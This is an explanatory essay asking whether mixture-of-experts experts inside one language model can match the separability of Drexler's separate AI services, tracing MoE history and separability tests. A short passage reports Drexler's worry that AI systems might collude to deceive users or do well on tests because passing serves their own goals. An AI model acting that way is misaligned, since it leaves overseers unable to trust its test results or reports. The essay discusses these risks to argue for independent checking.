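# Can mixture-of-experts and internal modularity replace separate AI services?

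## Why might one model with many experts stand in for many AI services?

Comprehensive AI services is a model of how artificial intelligence could become generally capable without any single system being so. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded kind of task for users or other systems, and that its makers can build, test and withdraw separately from other services. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that a large enough collection of these services, including some that develop new ones, would amount to general intelligence.

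AI has since developed differently, and a single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, neural networks in which some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts run for each input. Perhaps these experts act as separate services inside the model. Drexler pointed to an early network of this kind as a sign that AI systems divide labour on their own. If experts resembled separate services, a general model might keep some of the safety advantages that he claimed for a world of services.

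### General ability without a general agent

Drexler argued against the view, common in debates about AI risk, that superintelligence would be a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to get better at them. He started from what people want machines to do, such as drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem. None of these jobs requires every ability at once. His usual example is machine translation, in which the system takes text in one language, returns it in another, and stops when the text is translated. A very good translator would need to know a good deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use all that knowledge only to translate.

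Services can call on other services, as a self-driving car uses perception and planning. When no service fits a new task, one development service interprets the request and others propose a design, build it and test it. Drexler therefore attributes generality to the whole collection of services, which he calls a "pool of functionality". A single general agent would need much the same functions, but they would be hidden inside it. Developers of services can examine each component separately and have another system criticise it. Drexler did not think this removed the danger, because anyone with such services could still use them to build a risky general agent.

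The AI services model defines a component by what it does and leaves open how it does it, a principle taken from software engineering. By that principle alone, one huge network that did a hundred jobs would count as a hundred services. But the safety advantages depend on how the jobs are done. A developer can test a translator apart from a chemistry assistant only if the two are in fact different systems. In 2019 it was easy to confuse separate jobs with separate systems, because recognising faces and translating French were done by different networks.

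### What is inside a language model

A neural network consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it.

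In each layer, attention first brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of the current one, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward block then processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 4.6 if p is 1/100. This formula doesn't refer to subjects, tasks or services, so any division of labour inside the network develops because it helps predict the next token or because of some other pressure that engineers add.

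A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model differs only in the feed-forward block. In its place engineers put n parallel blocks, the experts, and a router, a small learned component that chooses k of them. In the layer that *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, every token goes through the same attention first. The router then compares the hidden state h with a list of numbers that it has learned for each expert. The comparison gives each expert a score, and only the k highest scorers run. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output as

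y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is the share that the router assigns to it. Suppose that k is 2 and the winning scores are 2 and 1. A common formula, the softmax, turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one: 73 per cent for the first expert and 27 for the second. The sum goes back into the hidden state, and the next layer has a router and experts of its own.

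OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, of which four run per token, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Each token therefore passes through 96 of the model's 768 experts, and each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four. The practical appeal of this design is that processing a token uses only 3.6 billion of the model's 21 billion weights. Other developers use larger pools of experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2.

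An expert is a component of a language model, not a small language model in its own right. It receives one hidden state (a list of numbers) at a time and returns another list, so it cannot read a sentence. The name Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, can be misread as eight models of seven billion weights each, which would make 56 billion. The total is 47 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that only the feed-forward blocks come in eight versions, while all the experts share the attention layers.

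### Experts as services in miniature

Drexler reasoned about experts by analogy with human organisations. A company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers because their bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, so different people can learn and apply them in parallel. He expected the same to hold for machine learning. He thought that putting a complex job into one opaque system would merely reproduce the division of labour inside that system and hide it.

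Drexler's evidence, in section 38.6, was a translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had described in 2017. A "managerial component" sent fragments of sentences to a few out of thousands of experts, which began with the same design and came to handle different aspects of text. Drexler concluded that labour can divide spontaneously, and he predicted that the incentives for it "can only grow" as tasks become wider and less tightly connected. That prediction goes far beyond the evidence. The experts had divided up what he called "peculiar" aspects of comprehension, some of them grammatical, and dividing text by grammar does not produce specialists in subjects such as chemistry.

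In Section 39.7, Drexler observed that many neural networks work by looking up near neighbours. They compare a list of numbers representing what is needed with stored lists representing what is available, and activate the closest matches. A router selects experts this way, and Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, uses the same technique to match billions of products and customers. Drexler thought it could also match whole tasks to whole AI systems, and he described the parts of a network selected this way as fine-grained "services" (his quotation marks). The parallel is sound for selection, but we learn little from it about what is selected. Shoes sold through Alibaba don't depend on its software, whereas an expert has learned to work on the hidden states of one particular network.

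Drexler anticipated this difficulty in Section 17.3, which discusses end-to-end training, where developers adjust a whole system at once for its final result. He worried that the functions inside such a system might be neither "identifiable" nor "separable", which would keep developers from training and testing them intensively. He answered that broad systems would probably develop a visible structure anyway, because a component that has learned one thing in depth is more robust. For example, a system that has only seen roads may fail when a child chases a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A model of human behaviour learned from many settings would do better. This is a good argument for broad training but a weaker one for separate components, because a single network trained on both roads and playgrounds can get the same benefit.

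Drexler also did not expect experts to have sharp boundaries. In discussing translation, he thought that a module for chemistry textbooks would benefit from models trained on mathematics, and that the best partition would be soft, meant to improve efficiency rather than to restrict any part. This did not weaken his case in 2019, because the boundary of a translation system lay at its input and output, and blurred divisions inside it hardly mattered.

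### What general models changed

General models removed that outer boundary. Drexler had thought such models unpromising because networks of the time transferred skills poorly even between similar video games, and he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on tasks as different as driving and witty conversation. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after his report. By 2023 a single model could translate, summarise, converse and write code, and Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would have to pack too much complexity into one system.

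Drexler kept the idea of separate AI services. A general model can fill a narrow role with some additional training or suitable instructions, and developers often combine several models in one product. By 2025, he was writing on his site, *AI Prospects*, that even the generalist has a "specialized role" in an ecosystem of AI.

A 2023 critique explained the shift from separate AI services to general models by cost. In an invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs a trillion dollars, so a hundred tasks cost a hundred trillion. If a general model instead costs 999 billion and each adaptation costs another billion, the first task still costs a trillion, but all hundred together cost less than 1.1 trillion. The same reasoning holds wherever training is expensive and its results carry over from task to task. Specialised systems would still exist because smaller models are cheaper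 to run, but most would be adapted from a few base models, and a flaw in a base model can turn up in every system adapted from it.

The services model has therefore held up better in what users see than in the underlying engineering. A company can sell a translator, a tutor and a coding assistant that are all the same network with different instructions. If it stops selling the tutor, the network keeps the ability to tutor. Operators can put filters and rules around a general model, but separating abilities within the model itself would have to rely on boundaries between its internal parts, so the soft partition that was harmless in a translator becomes the concern.

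### Division of labour and separability

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the engineering problem. Developers cannot isolate, update or improve a single ability of a model built as one unit without retraining and redeploying the whole model. Mixture-of-experts models could help, since they consist of many small parts, most of them idle at any moment. But an ordinary mixture-of-experts model sends the tokens of one text to different experts, and over the course of a task it ends up using most or all of them.

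Division of labour describes which parts run, or contribute, for which inputs, and an observer can establish it by watching the router. Separability is the degree to which people can test, use, remove, replace and shield a part without the rest, and watching the router is not enough to establish it. An imaginary expert might run for 60 per cent of the tokens in chemistry texts and 5 per cent of all others. It is twelve times as active on chemistry as elsewhere, so it looks specialised, but if chemistry makes up one token in a hundred, only about 11 per cent of its work is chemistry. Switching it off might do most of its damage to other subjects, and the model might still answer chemistry questions with the remaining experts.

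A general model could thus divide its labour very finely and still have no part that anyone can remove cleanly. Drexler's prediction was about the division of labour, but experts could stand in for services only if they were also separable. The question is how separable they are, or how separable training can make them.

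## What does a separate service offer that part of a network must match?

Suppose a hospital uses AI to translate discharge letters for patients who read little English, check new prescriptions against the drugs a patient already takes, and turn the record of a stay into a bill. The hospital can buy three services from three suppliers, or it can run one general model with different instructions for each job. On an ordinary day the staff might not notice which it had chosen, but the choice matters when one of the jobs goes wrong or has to change.

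The experts in a general model could replace separate services only if some group of them gave the hospital what the separation between suppliers gave it. The eight tests below specify what that is. A "part" can be one expert, a group of experts or any other piece of a network that engineers can identify.

| Test | A part passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope and interface | people can state what it is for, what goes in and what comes out |
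| 2. Testing in isolation | results from testing it alone still hold when it works with the rest |
| 3. Use without the rest | it does its job when the other parts are absent |
| 4. Removal or withholding | its ability goes when it goes, for everyone or for chosen users, and other abilities stay |
| 5. Replacement | people can update or exchange it without changing anything else |
| 6. Limited information | it receives only the information that its job requires |
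| 7. Local failure | its errors and breakdowns do not spread |
| 8. Independence | it errs on different cases from another part, so that one can check the other |

Most of these come from remarks scattered through Drexler's report, and he took several from software engineering, where they are decades old. Part of a network can pass any of them to a degree.

### Knowing what a part does

The hospital's drug checker takes a list of drugs and doses, with the patient's age and kidney function, and returns warnings. If it starts writing to the insurer, anyone can recognize the fault without knowing how the checker works. Drexler's rule of defining a component by what it does extends to its interface, which is how other components call on it. He added that a network's abilities can have limits even when their exact boundaries are unclear. We can be confident that a vision system doesn't prove theorems,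 even though nobody can read its weights.

A service's stated scope was a reasonable guide to its abilities when networks were trained for one job. A hospital's drug checker adapted from a general language model can probably also write a sonnet, so its stated scope describes what it should do but little of what it can do. An expert inside a network has an interface only in the sense that engineers know the exact format of its input and output. They can't tell from that format what the expert is for.

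Testing services in isolation takes far less work. Suppose each of the three jobs has a thousand kinds of case worth testing. If the services don't affect one another, 3,000 tests cover them all. If any case in one job can change how the system handles the other two, there are a billion combinations, and testers will try only a tiny fraction of them. Drexler also argued that a component embedded in a system with its own goals might do well in a test because passing serves those goals. Developers avoid that ambiguity by testing the component separately.

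Even an isolated test can mislead if it is too short. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, well but imperfectly insulated walls separate the rooms, and poorly insulated partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in aggregate, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door and not on that of any particular cubicle there.

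A hospital that tests its AI translator and drug checker only briefly could wrongly conclude that they are independent. If the translator renders a drug's name in an unusual way, the phrase may enter patients' records and, months later, the drug checker's input.

### Taking parts out and putting new ones in

Dividing a program into pieces does not by itself make the pieces replaceable. David Parnas showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a small program that indexes titles. The program lists each title once for every word in it, moving words from the front to the back so that each word comes first once, and sorts the results alphabetically. "Treasure Island" therefore appears under T and, as "Island Treasure", under I.

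Most programmers would make each step a module, with one to read the titles, another to shift the words, a third to sort and a fourth to print. All four then depend on how the titles are stored in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to rewrite every one. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on the storage format. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five, so the same change affects only that module. Under this principle, which he called information hiding, designers should list the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the rest.

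The hospital's billing codes are likely to change. If billing is a separate service, its supplier updates that service and the pharmacists have no reason to recheck the drug warnings. If the hospital uses one model for all three jobs, retraining it on the new codes changes weights that the other two jobs may also use. A careful safety officer would then have to repeat the tests for all three, because the update could have side effects that make the earlier results unreliable.

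Parnas also described what it takes to use a part without the rest. In his design, the module that stores lines could become the basis of a question-answering system because it doesn't need the sorting and printing modules, although they depend on it. He warned that removing anything becomes much harder when low-level modules also call on high-level ones. An expert taken out of a network by itself has no text to work on, so the realistic test is to run a group of experts with the attention layers but without the other experts. For the hospital, a drug checker running alone on its own computer would bring few abilities that anyone could misuse.

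Conversely, the rest of the system must work when a part is removed. With separate services, the hospital can withdraw the translation service the same afternoon it makes a dangerous mistake and keep checking prescriptions. It can also withhold a service from some staff, such as by letting only pharmacists ask the drug checker about lethal doses. With a single model, the hospital can only use instructions or a filter to keep billing clerks from that knowledge, and a clerk who gets around the filter will have access to it.

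A group of experts could pass one of these two tests and fail the other. For example, the group might translate well by itself, but the remaining experts might also be able to translate. The hospital could then install the group anywhere as a translator, but removing it would not remove translation from the main model.

### Keeping information and errors where they belong

The rule that a part should receive only what it needs comes from the computer security principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires. The hospital's translator, for example, doesn't need the payment records. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes mechanisms for enforcing such rules. One is the protected subsystem, a bundle of procedures and data that other programs can enter only at designated points. Saltzer and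 Schroeder used "confinement" for the harder problem of letting a borrowed program work with data while ensuring it cannot release them. The hospital has this problem with its translator, which must read the whole discharge letter but shouldn't send it anywhere else.

In Drexler's version of the rule, which suits neural networks, a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code the components use among themselves. The argument is unusually strong because it does not require understanding what happens inside them. Drexler allowed that a component can infer some information it was not given. For example, a billing service that never sees a diagnosis can still infer kidney failure from three dialysis sessions a week. But nobody could derive an encyclopedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

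One general model can pass part of this test. The hospital can open a separate session for each job and supply only the documents for that job, which protects the patients' data about as well as three services would. Separate sessions do not limit what the model learned in training, since they all use the same weights and therefore have the same knowledge of poisons. The model also does not limit what each expert within a layer receives, because every expert the router selects gets the token's whole hidden state.

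Simon's best-known illustration is about failures. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of a thousand parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, so he loses only the group he is working on. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus loses a hundred parts' work per interruption on average, and Hora loses about five. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch, but an exact calculation from his assumptions gives closer to two thousand.

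Three separate services give the hospital some of Hora's advantage, because the drug warnings continue if billing crashes. Errors that don't cause a crash matter more, and separation also helps people find their cause. According to a 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes, engineers can trace errors to specific modules and search only there. When a general model begins to misread doses, the engineers don't know where to start looking.

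Independence matters because the hospital can use one service to check another. The English phrase "once a day" is risky in a Spanish letter, for example, because "once" is Spanish for eleven. Suppose the translator gets a dose wrong in one letter in a thousand, and the drug checker, reading the translated letter, misses one wrong dose in a hundred. If their errors have unrelated causes, a wrong dose reaches a patient in one letter in 100,000. If the same fault causes both errors, the checker may miss nearly all the wrong doses, and the rate rises towards one in a thousand.

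Drexler wanted independent systems to stop advanced AI systems from colluding to deceive their users. He listed conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of systems, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that all the systems can observe. He proposed using many diverse systems, including critics, any one of which could expose a deception. He also proposed giving each system only the information it needs for its own task and keeping no memory between problems.

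Experts trained together in one network share a training history and an objective, so they seem poorly suited to checking one another. Shared errors are a more realistic worry than collusion for components this small.

### Composing and partitioning

Drexler thought that, in practice, developers compose AI systems from separately built components, such as a self-driving car's vision and planning. He thought AI safety researchers had fallen into the habit of starting with a unitary system that does everything and asking how to divide it, because they took the single general agent as their model.

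Testing depends heavily on whether the parts or the whole came first. In a composed system, each part had a purpose and worked before it joined the others, so its makers have already stated its scope and tested it alone. They can still blur the boundaries between parts later, for instance by training all the parts together. In a partitioned system, someone has to find the boundaries, and there may not be any good ones.

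Experts are a case of partitioning, although they look composed because engineers choose their number and size. Engineers don't assign tasks to the experts. Training adjusts all of them together to lower a single prediction error, so what each one does is its share of what the whole network learned.

Parnas's two designs for the index could produce exactly the same running program, but he still considered them substantially different systems because people use other representations of a program to understand and change it. To him a module was a "responsibility assignment", a decision about who works on what, more than a stretch of code. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has no such assignment. Its developers have the training program and the data, but neither records what expert 17 in layer 9 is responsible for. The boundaries would have to exist in the weights themselves, whereas Parnas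 did not require them to exist in the running program.

A trained network might still contain nearly separate parts. Simon expected most complex systems to be nearly decomposable, because those that grow out of stable smaller pieces, like Hora's watches, have time to evolve. It isn't obvious that this applies to training, which adjusts the whole network at every step and has no counterpart to the phone calls that interrupt Hora's work. Simon's claim also has weaknesses for the systems he was describing. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these mattered less. He conceded, in a passage reproduced in the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, that important systems without a hierarchy might largely "escape our observation and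 our understanding". If so, systems with neat parts may seem common partly because they are the ones we know how to study.

### Objections to the comparison

Perhaps the tests require something that capable systems cannot have. After several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks do not break into separable subtasks. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the post, or what would pass between them.

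Ngo left open whether a general system would have modules, but he thought that requiring people to specify, or even understand, the modules' roles and connections would make the system uncompetitive, because networks find better arrangements when left to learn their own. He also warned against calling every useful piece of machinery a service. By that standard, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and a combination of such services could be as dangerous as any single agent.

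The hospital's jobs show some of what he meant. A translator needs to know something about drugs to render "do not take with warfarin" correctly, so its work overlaps with the drug checker's however carefully the hospital separates them. The success of general models also supports his view on competition. But his argument bears mainly on the first test. Engineers can still switch off a part that nobody designed or understands and see whether one ability disappears while the others survive. They can also try to run the part alone or replace it. But without a stated scope, they have no assurance about cases they didn't try, which is a serious loss for a drug checker. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly worse checker in return for a clear account of what it covers.

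The economist Robin Hanson approached the same dispute through the theory of the firm. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he observed that Drexler and his critics seemed to agree that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides. They disagreed about efficiency. The critics expected large "lumps", services covering so many tasks that breaking them up would be wasteful.

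Economists call a similar choice "make or buy". A firm tends to do a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson wrote that this is why most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. By this reasoning, translation is easy to buy because the contract can specify that the supplier receives text and returns text, but drug checking may belong closer to the doctors who prescribe.

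Hanson's comparison holds up less well for the cost of training, where one expensive general model can serve many jobs and the lumps have become large. He also predicted that systems of much greater scope would need much more internal structure, and thought that people who expected otherwise were making a beginner's mistake about large software. He may well be right, but a system can have that structure and still fail the tests. Similarly, a large company may be unable to sell one of its departments because they all use the same payroll and computers.

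Real services are much less separate than they appear in the hospital example. The three suppliers may rent computers from the same company, read the same patient database and adapt their products from the same base model. Drexler acknowledged that connected services could behave in ways nobody intended, and might even come to act like an agent with goals. He expected developers to learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, and he thought this would be easier than confining one powerful system that rewrites itself. He also called for more study of the problem.

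This objection lowers the standard for an internal part on some tests, because the fair comparison is with an ordinary commercial service. Three services adapted from one base model may be hardly more independent than three sets of instructions for a single model, so the hospital should be wary of using one to check another. But the hospital could still cancel the billing contract and keep translating letters.

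## How did mixture-of-experts turn from dividing tasks to saving computation?

The mixtures of experts that researchers built around 1990 looked more like the hospital's three suppliers than today's models do. Each expert was a complete small network that took in a problem and returned a whole answer. A separate gating network, the forerunner of the router, set how much each answer counted. Researchers wanted to divide a job into subtasks. Engineers who revived the design in the 2010s wanted larger networks that needed little more computation to run. They kept the word "expert" for a part with a different purpose.

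### Keeping subtasks apart

A network that learns several subtasks can get worse at one while it learns another, because every correction changes weights that the subtasks share. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues called this interference in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) and proposed to reduce it by giving the subtasks to separate experts. After a mistake, training changes only the gating network and the experts that handled the case, so the other experts keep what they have learned and the design comes close to passing the replacement test.

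John Hampshire and Alex Waibel had already built such a system to recognise Japanese speech sounds, using six speakers and six separately trained experts. But the finished system had no dedicated expert for one of the men. It recognised his speech by blending the experts for the other three men, so removing one of those experts would probably have affected recognition of both him and the man whose expert was removed.

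Their method works only if someone knows the right division in advance. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the system to learn the division during training, and they found that this depended on how they measured error.

### Cooperation and competition

Suppose that the correct answer is 10, that two experts answer 11 and 7, and that the gating network gives each of them a share of one half. Earlier systems compared the correct answer with the blend of the experts' answers:

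E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Here d is the correct answer, oᵢ is the answer of expert i and pᵢ is its share. For single numbers, the double bars and the exponent mean the squared difference. The blend is 9, so the error is 1. Training reduces the error by raising both answers, including the 11 that is already too high. When the experts answer 12 and 8, the blend is 10 and the error is zero, but neither expert is right on its own.

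Under this formula, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave. If one of them changes, the others have to change too. Jacobs and colleagues found that such experts "cooperate nicely" but that the system tends to use many of them for each case. They replaced the formula with one that compares each expert with the correct answer separately:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−‖d − oᵢ‖² / 2)

The exponential measures how well an expert's answer fits. It equals 1 for a perfect answer and falls quickly as the answer gets worse, to 0.61 for the expert that answers 11 and 0.011 for the one that answers 7. With equal shares, the first expert accounts for 98 per cent of the total fit and the second for 2 per cent. Training multiplies each expert's correction by its percentage. The first expert is off by 1 and gets a correction of 0.98, downwards this time, while the second is off by 3 but gets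 a correction of only about 0.05.

The better expert therefore learns about eighteen times as much from this case, even though its mistake is only a third as large. Meanwhile the gating network moves the shares from 50:50 towards 98:2, so the better expert starts with a larger share of the next similar case. If it gets the whole share, the error falls from 1.18 to 0.5 even before its answer improves. The advantage keeps growing until one expert handles nearly all cases of that kind.

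Scoring the experts separately does not by itself produce this effect. Jacobs and colleagues also considered the average of the separate squared errors, Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖². Early in training, when the shares are still equal, that formula would correct the second expert in the example three times as strongly as the first, because its error is three times as large. The expert with the smallest error would therefore learn slowest, whereas under the logarithmic formula it learns fastest.

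Under competition, the experts still affect one another a little, since one expert's improvement can reduce another's share. But that improvement can't push another expert's answer away from the correct one, which is what happened to the expert that answered 11.

### What the first experts divided

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 75 people saying four vowels, roughly those in "heed", "hid", "had" and "hod". They represented each vowel by two numbers, the two lowest resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract. "Heed" and "hid" overlap on these measures, as do "had" and "hod", but the two pairs lie well apart. Each expert could only draw one straight line between vowels.

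After training on 50 speakers, mixtures of four or eight experts and single networks of about the same size all classified 90 per cent of the vowels from the other 25 speakers correctly. The mixtures learned faster, needing about 1,100 passes through the data, while the single networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. In one run with eight experts, one expert learned to separate "heed" from "hid", and two others shared the slightly curved boundary between "had" and "hod". The gating network did not use the remaining five. Across all the runs, only two or three experts ended up with a noticeable share, whether the mixture had four or eight.

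A recent reconstruction, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, again divided the vowels into phonetically meaningful groups but did not reproduce the twofold gain in speed. The division of labour seems to be the more reliable result, though it is easy to get when four vowels form two well-separated pairs.

A companion study of vision came closer to separate services. Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto had used an earlier version of the system to identify and locate objects, and Jacobs and Jordan repeated the work with the competitive error in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. They placed one of nine objects at one of nine positions on a simulated retina, and the system had to report either what the object was or where it was. Two of the three experts had a hidden layer, an intermediate processing stage that lets a network learn more complicated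 distinctions. The third had none and could learn only the simpler task, location. In every run, this expert took over location and one of the other two took over identification.

But the researchers had told the gating network which of the two questions they were asking, so it only had to learn which expert suited each one. In their robotics experiment, a simulated arm had to move payloads of different masses, and the gating network received a label for each payload, such as A or B, but not its mass. The system still came to use different experts for light, medium and heavy payloads, although nobody had given it those categories.

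Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the information available to the gating network strongly influenced how the system divided a harder vowel task. A gating network that receives a task label can easily divide the work by task, but the router in a language model receives the hidden state of one token, which contains much besides the subject of the text.

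### Paying for only part of a network

For the next two decades, most work on mixtures of experts still aimed to divide problems well. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs (1991) arranged gating networks in a tree, so that one splits the inputs into broad regions and others split those regions further. In 1994 they described a faster way to train such a tree, which alternates between estimating how responsible each expert is for each case and adjusting the experts to fit the cases assigned to them.

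In these systems every expert ran for every input, even if its share of the output was close to zero. The waste hardly mattered with eight tiny experts, but running a thousand large ones would have needed a thousand times as much computation as running one.

Around 2013, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were studying "conditional computation", in which each input activates only a small part of a network. A network could then hold far more weights than it used at any moment. Learning which parts to activate was difficult because training works by measuring how a tiny change in a weight affects the error, and a tiny change usually leaves an on-or-off decision unchanged. Bengio's group looked for ways to estimate how the weights behind these decisions should change.

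In the same year, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever built a network with two layers of experts, each layer with its own gating network. They trained it on handwritten digits shifted to random positions. Experts in the first layer came to differ by where the digit was, and experts in the second by which digit it was. The training labels did not specify this division. The network saved no computation, however, because all the experts still ran.

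### Thousands of experts in a layer

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the saving practical in 2017, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They placed a layer of experts between two layers of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. At each word, the gating network scored all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores ran, typically four. The chosen experts' shares of the output could still vary smoothly, so ordinary training could use those shares to adjust the gating network.

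Their largest language model had 131,072 experts and about 137 billion weights, which was enormous for the time. It made worse predictions than a version with half as many experts, possibly because each expert received too little text. The smaller version made far better predictions than a conventional network that used the same computation per word.

Shazeer's team also published a table of examples from a system that translated English into French. For three of the 2,048 experts in one layer, it lists the phrases for which the gating network gave that expert the largest shares. One expert was used for the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a critical role". Another was used for words about speed, including "rapidly" and "swiftly". The third, which comes closest to specialising in a subject, was used for phrases about research and innovation. These were the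 "peculiar" specialists from which Drexler concluded that labour divides spontaneously. The table includes only the strongest examples for each expert, so it doesn't show what else those experts were used for.

In one respect, the 2017 design returned to the error measure that Jacobs and colleagues had rejected. The layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, and training measures only the error in the whole network's final prediction. Two experts that run for the same word can therefore learn to compensate for each other, like the pair that output 12 and 8. An individual expert also no longer produces an answer that can be checked against the correct one.

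Unused experts also became a problem. In the vowel experiment, the gating network could leave five of the eight experts unused and still solve the task. In a large model, unused experts take up expensive memory without contributing, and Shazeer's team found that the gating network tended to choose the same few. They added load balancing, a training pressure that spreads the work more evenly. An even workload makes good use of the hardware whether or not the task divides into equal parts.

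### From GShard to DeepSeekMoE

Google's GShard (2020) brought this design to the transformer, the attention-based network that underlies current language models. Its largest version, with 600 billion weights, translated 100 languages into English and sent each token to two of the 2,048 experts in a layer. Much of the work went into software that spread the model over 2,048 chips, and the division into experts now also determined which chip held which weights.

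The Switch Transformer, which Google described in 2021, simplified routing to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion weights. Smaller versions learned up to seven times as fast as comparable dense models on the same hardware. In December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that was open and became widely used. It uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token, and it matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, on most of the tests Mistral reported.

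DeepSeekMoE, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, revived some of the interest in specialisation in 2024. Its designers worried that a few large experts would each have to hold unrelated knowledge, and that many would learn the same common things. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they split each large expert into several smaller ones and moved common knowledge into shared experts that always run. A layer that uses two of its 16 experts can combine them in 120 ways. If each expert is split into quarters, the layer can use eight of 64 with the same amount of computation, which allows more than four billion combinations.

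The experts DeepSeek aimed for were still quite unlike Drexler's chemists and accountants. Finer experts can reduce duplication even if none of them covers a field that people would recognise, and if the useful unit is a combination of eight experts, a single one may be harder to interpret than before. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* distinguishes this effort from a later stage, in which developers mainly ask whether adding experts keeps reducing prediction error when the number of active weights stays the same.

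### The models of late 2026

The table shows how far developers have taken this in current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its figures come from Kimi (the model line of the Chinese company Moonshot AI), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*. The last two columns leave out shared experts. Kimi K3 has two of these per layer, and the DeepSeek models have one.

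| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 128 | 4 |

Mixtral used more than a quarter of its weights for each token, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use less than 4 per cent. Mistral has moved in the same direction with its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which uses 49 billion of its trillion weights for each token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

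Kimi K3 has experts in 92 of its 93 layers, for a total of 82,432, not counting shared experts. Each token passes through 1,472 of them. A developer who wanted to give every expert a specific job would have to write more than 80,000 job descriptions.

K3 has 896 experts for engineering reasons. Its design, LatentMoE, compresses each token's hidden state from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. This roughly halves each expert's weights, its computation and the data that chips must exchange to reach it. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that developers can therefore double both the number of experts and the number chosen for each token while keeping all three totals about the same. By that calculation, K3's 896 experts with 16 chosen require about as much memory, computation and data exchange as 448 experts with eight chosen would without compression.

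### What the training rewards

Developers now choose the number and size of experts to get the best predictions from a given amount of computation. Adding experts helps because, as *Slicing and Dicing* notes, a larger pool needs more memory but hardly any more computation per token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that its new expert layers, together with changes to attention, training and data, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. That figure measures ability relative to computation, and an expert's contribution to it doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell what the expert does.

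Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately and using its experts evenly, not for having experts whose roles people can recognise. Suppose one version of a model has an expert for medicine and another spreads medicine over forty experts that also handle law, cooking and punctuation. If the two predict text equally well and use their experts equally evenly, they get the same training score. A medical expert could still develop if it improved prediction.

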